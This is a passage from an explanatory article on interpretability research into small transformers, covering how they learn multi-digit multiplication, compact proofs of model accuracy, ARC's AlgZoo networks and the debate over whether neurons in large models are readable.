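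About a year earlier, researchers had seen much the same pattern in a model's answers. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on five-digit factors. In one version of the task, only the first and last digits of the second factor could vary, as in 40003. The two partial products then overlap only at positions 4 and 5 of the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct digits at each position, where guessing would get 10%:

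| Position in the answer | Second factor like 40003 | Any five-digit second factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 98.6 | 91.3 |
| 8 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| 7 | 95.2 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 85.1 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.4 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 32.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy drops sharply where the model has to add several products, and this comparison requires no access to the model's internals.

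A model that writes out partial products can still fail if it has to add them all at once. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model wrote correct partial products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The format required it to add as many as nine of them in a single step, whereas Bai and colleagues' steps included a running total.

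### Testing the explanation

If the failed model lacks the running sum, training it to compute the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h-\hat c_k\big)^2$$

Here *z* is an estimate of the running sum for position *k*, obtained by linear regression from attention head *h* in the second layer, and λ is the weight of the new term. With this loss, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with *c*₅ last. Its attention patterns resembled those of the first successful model, although one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

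This explanation meets the standard that Lee and colleagues set for explaining a known error, because it led to a test that could have failed. It also led to a repair, unlike most of the interpretations in the earlier cases. But the new loss gives the model the correct running sum for every position. The researchers didn't compare it with a loss for another intermediate result, such as the carries alone, so other kinds of help might also have worked.

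The idea for the repair also did not require the reverse engineering. The running sum comes from the rules of long multiplication, so anyone could have proposed training a model to predict it. But finding the running sum inside the successful model gave a reason to expect that this training would work. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is specific to multiplication.

### Other training changes that work

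Qiu and colleagues got small transformers to multiply five-digit numbers without written steps or an added loss. They reversed the answer so that the units digit came first, added layers, and increased the share of easy examples, in which the second factor had only one digit that could differ from zero:

| Change | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answer | 0.0% |
| More easy examples | 0.0% |
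| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answer | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

This may explain why Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model failed, since it had extra layers and reversed digits but no extra easy examples. It also limits their conclusion about standard training, because changing the mix of examples may be enough to avoid the local optimum. But Qiu and colleagues found that too many easy examples also lowered accuracy, because the model then trained on too few hard ones.

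They had examined their models' attention patterns before choosing these changes. When the second factor had a single digit, three attention heads seemed to have different functions. In a follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), they replaced each head's output with its average. Replacing one head's output raised the loss on basic digit products from 0.000 to 5.552, while replacing the output of either of the other two had little effect. A second head mattered most for carries, and the third for carries that cause further carries.

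With the answer reversed, one head could use answer digits that the model had already written, which makes chains of carries easier to handle. This plausibly explains why reversing helps, but earlier studies had already found that it does, so the trick was not discovered through interpretation.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) made an even smaller change in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, putting a space between neighbouring digits. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without them reached 1%. The training used no written steps or added loss, and the answers began with the highest digit.

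A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between the answer digits, the same position must represent one digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because it gives the model a free position to work out each digit. They haven't ruled out that the extra positions help simply by allowing more computation.

At the space before an answer digit, the model's activations lie on a ring, and the angle around it corresponds to the carry. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers copied the activations from one problem to another with a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same digit sum. For example, if the digit sum is 47 and the carry is 10, the running sum is 57 and the answer digit is 7. Activations from a problem with a carry of 5 should change the running sum to 52 and the digit to 2.

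For position 3, copying activations from the fifth of six layers produced the predicted digit in 84% of cases. This is better evidence than a probe gives because it shows that the copied activations affect the answer. But because the digit sums matched, the test doesn't show whether the model stores the carry or the whole running sum. For some other positions, the model first assembles the carry at a neighbouring space.

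### What the remaining errors look like

Satariyan and colleagues' model made most of its remaining errors in the middle digits, and the wrong digit was almost always off by one. A carry that is off by one would cause this. A small error in representing the digit would too, because the model's input representations place the digits in order around a circle.

On a pentagonal prism, a slip around one of the pentagons would give a different kind of error, in which the wrong digit has the same parity (even or odd) as the right one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found such errors in *Close enough?*, using Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model they hadn't specially trained. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the right digit. Random wrong digits would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

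Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more reliably than the exact digit, as Fourier components would allow. They haven't looked inside the model to check. Llama and Gemma models of similar size didn't show the pattern, so the explanation may not extend beyond the Qwen family. (Those models were also much less accurate, which might hide it.)

### A cellular automaton that multiplies long numbers

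Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication requires long-range dependencies. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei therefore replaced the line of digits with a grid and the transformer with a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours.

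The numbers are binary, and the cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. At each step, values outside the first column move one row down and one column towards it. This brings every product to the row for its place in the answer. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row:

$$v_i'=(v_i \bmod 2)+\left\lfloor\frac{v_{i-1}}{2}\right\rfloor+\text{value arriving from the next column}$$

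To multiply 3 by 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with a 1 in each of the top two cells of both columns. The first column then changes as follows:

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is one 1 and one 8, or 9.

Wei's network has 321 parameters and learned this rule in about 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits) without an error in 50 test pairs at each of the longer lengths. But Qiu and colleagues reported their 99.9% accuracy for factors of the same length as those in training.

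The automaton gets a lot of help, however. Its grid already contains every partial product in the right alignment. Each cell also receives cos(π*v*), which is 1 if its value *v* is even and −1 if it is odd, so the network doesn't have to learn to compute parity. Training provides the correct next state for random stages of the calculation. The network only has to learn one local rule, while the models of Bai and colleagues had to learn which digits to multiply and where to add the results.

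The grid alone isn't enough either. Wei gave it to five other architectures, including three kinds of transformer. They learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply their own predictions repeatedly. The difficulty therefore depends on how well the representation suits the architecture.

This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' account of the models they studied. A two-layer transformer that reads digits in a line has to gather information from distant positions, and the failed model didn't learn to do so. Wei's automaton avoids this by taking more steps as the numbers get longer, with 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can take extra steps only by writing more tokens. Wei tested only binary numbers, and decimal carries would require a more complicated rule.

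### What current models can do

Bai and colleagues' result concerns small models that must answer without written steps or tools. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago article about their research, says more broadly that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. That was closer to the truth for older models. In 2024 tests by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4 got only 6 of 100 four-digit products right.

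Current models do much better. In June 2026, sanand0 updated *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test in which each model attempts seven multiplication problems five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right, including those with nine-digit factors. A year earlier, no model had solved the nine-digit problem.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) ran a larger test in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits, so two four-digit factors without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64. GPT-5.4's accuracy was about 68% at that difficulty, according to the fitted curve, and fell to 50% at about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100 and began to fail only at around 360, equivalent to ten-digit factors with one zero in each. It also wrote at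 least ten times as much output as the other models.

Neither test separates out the answers that models give without written steps, so the scores don't show whether these models could multiply that way, as Bai and colleagues required. The models may also use a different mechanism. Satariyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which large pretrained models relied on many rules of thumb about the size of the inputs and had no explicit procedure for carrying.

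Models can still get long calculations wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

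## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer from its mechanism

Bai and colleagues worked out where their successful multiplication model stores the product of each pair of digits, but they didn't measure how much of its accuracy this explains. One possible measure is a proof. If an account of a model's mechanism is correct and complete, we should be able to use it to prove that the model is accurate without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a transformer so small that they could also check every input and see what the proofs missed.

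The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

### How the model finds the largest number

The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers and strongly favours large ones. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The model then copies whatever it attends to into its answer. In symbols, the score for answering *m* is roughly

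$$\text{score}(m)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i\,C(t_i,m),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{1.236\,t_i}}{\sum_j e^{1.236\,t_j}}$$

where *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the four numbers, *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that *t*ᵢ receives, and *C*(*t*, *m*) is the number of points that *t* gives to the answer *m*. A number gives itself about 21.7 points more than it gives the average wrong answer.

For the input 50, 49, 30, 10, the 50 gets 77% of the attention, the 49 gets 23%, and the other two get almost none. If the average of 21.7 points applies, 50 scores about (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or 12 points, higher than 49. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and 50 scores only 1.5 points higher than 49.

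This account ignores some small contributions. One depends on the order of the numbers, and removing its effect on attention barely changes the model's accuracy. Another goes from the last number to the output without passing through the attention head, and is typically about 2.5 points. That doesn't matter when 50 leads by 12 points, but it could reverse a lead of 1.5.

The copying is also less reliable for numbers below about 7, which sometimes add more points to another number than to themselves. Only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers, so a model could get all of those inputs wrong and still score above 99.9%.

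### Longer and shorter proofs

Each proof uses a procedure *C* that takes a model's weights and calculates a figure. Gross and colleagues proved that, for every model *M* of this design, the figure is never higher than the true accuracy:

$$C(M)\le \Pr_x\big[M(x)\text{ is correct}\big]$$

A mistaken account of the mechanism can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy, but it can't make the guarantee false. The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the procedure needs.

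The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

A second proof relies on attention taking an average. To show that the model is right on 50, 10, 30, 20, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. The procedure only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, so it checks at most 64³ (262,144) combinations, in a few arrangements each. It also assumes the least favourable order. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%, because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever the model might fail on one of the simpler ones.

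Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, so a procedure can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. It can also examine the attention, the copying and the direct path separately, and assume the worst value of each. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the counts rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
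| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Parts examined separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Attention simplified to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Without any understanding of that structure, they would have to measure 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers.

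The averaging trick uses a little understanding of a calculation to improve a guarantee about it. Suppose two parts of a calculation depend on the same number *y*. When *y* is 0, the first part adds 5 and the second subtracts about 5. When *y* is 1, the signs reverse. The second part also varies by up to 0.1 in either direction for unrelated reasons. Their sum never falls below −0.1, but a procedure that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −5 − 5.1 = −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on *y* can move its average for each *y* into the first part, which cancels the large values and gives the correct limit of −0.1.

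The guarantees also depended on how well the interpretation fitted each model. Among proofs of similar length that simplified the attention to one pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention was closer to that pattern. The size of a guarantee can therefore be used to grade an interpretation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

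### Small errors that add up

An invented example shows why the shorter proofs guarantee so much less. A network receives two digits, *x* and *y*, and answers that the first is larger if this score is positive:

$$x-y+u(x)+v(y)$$

The first two terms are the mechanism. The other two are leftovers with no known explanation, and both always lie between -0.75 and 0.75. Establishing these bounds takes 20 measurements, one for each value of each leftover, whereas testing the network on every pair of digits takes 100.

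In the worst case, the leftovers add up to 1.5, so the network must be right whenever the digits differ by 2 or more. That covers 72 of the 100 pairs. Another 10 pairs are ties, where either answer is acceptable, so the proof guarantees 82% accuracy. Any errors must be among the remaining 18 pairs, which somebody could test individually.

With more leftovers of the same size, the guarantee quickly gets worse. The last column shows the accuracy to expect if the leftovers are independent and take all values in their range equally often:

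| Leftovers | Measurements | Worst total error | Guaranteed accuracy | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 82% | 99% |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 52% | 98% |
| 8 | 80 | 6 | 22% | 95% |

The network hardly gets worse, because leftovers mostly cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they do.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem. The model's table of attention between numbers is the product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the second strongest, so keeping only the strongest causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay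 small in practice. Larger models have many more layers in which errors could build up.

They also found no shorter way to check the copying than to multiply out its matrices, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model. Anyone who only wanted to know the model's accuracy could test it on a random sample of inputs, so the proofs are more useful as a test of the explanation.

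### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on proofs, also asks for estimates, which don't have to hold in the worst case. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC presents them as test cases in a debate about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from complete reverse engineering towards solving practical problems directly. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work.

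In the task that ARC has studied most, a network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and gives the position of the second-largest. The smallest network reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up with the values

$$p=\max(0,\,x_1-x_0),\qquad q=\max(0,\,x_0-x_1)$$

where *x*₀ is the first number and *x*₁ is the second. The score is *p* − *q* for the first position and *q* − *p* for the second. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then *p* is 2 and *q* is 0, so the first position wins by 2 to −2. That is correct, because 3 is the smaller number.

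The trained network does nearly the same. When the numbers are close together, it multiplies each by a coefficient before comparing them. The two coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC calculated from the geometry that the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while measuring such a rare error by random sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

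### Two tests of understanding

ARC tests an explanation by using it to estimate the model's accuracy. The estimate has to follow from the model's structure and not from running the model on examples. One way to judge it is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the typical error of a sample of *n* inputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

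For a model that is 95.3% accurate, estimating the accuracy from 1,000 random inputs gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate that uses as much computing as those 1,000 runs should have an error no larger than that. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over copies of the model, each made by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly.

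The stricter test is called surprise accounting. It counts everything about the model that an explanation has to take as a coincidence, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the ten-parameter network, the bill is as follows:

| What ARC had to check | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
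| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, because the explanation gives nearly the exact accuracy. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model in training. Nobody has measured that number for this network, but ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible.

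This test also shows why checking every case doesn't count as understanding. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so an explanation that covered them one by one would soon contain more surprise than the network's weights could account for. Gross and colleagues' method also penalises exhaustive checking, but only through the length of the proof.

### What remains unexplained at 432 parameters

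ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has not managed to explain this larger network fully.

Five of the neurons form a fairly separate group, and ARC derived approximate formulas for them. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. After the inputs 4 and 9, these neurons hold 4 and 5, which add up to the new maximum of 9. Two others help compute what the maximum would be without one of the recent numbers, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum.

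ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. As with long multiplication, knowing a method that works doesn't show which method the trained network learned, and ARC has not managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the designed one. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and errors in the approximate formulas matter more for more complicated neurons.

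ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, and says that success would be a major breakthrough. In his August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still described such estimates as surprisingly difficult. Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary accuracy, but it is much weaker for estimating the probability of very rare failures, which is one of the uses ARC has in mind for an alternative method.

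### The dispute over readable neurons

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gave a far more optimistic picture of models with billions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire and took part in the early research on neurons in InceptionV1 and CLIP. Much of the field had concluded from that research that networks often store unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run short of space. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a main reason they use sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the concepts.

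Cammarata now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

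Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor considers and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata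 agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can describe, while ARC tests whether an explanation accounts for what the whole model does. ARC has a formula for five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network. This is more precise than a description such as "Titanic", but ARC still can't estimate the network's accuracy efficiently. Describing every neuron in Qwen would not by itself show how often the model is wrong, though it might suggest where to look for errors, as the baseball detector did for whales and sharks.

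Later work supports part of Cammarata's claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a readable neuron is often only a small part of an explanation.

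Size adds to this problem. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers, and its loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token was about twenty times as high in the largest. There are therefore far more neurons to read in the largest model, even if every one is readable.
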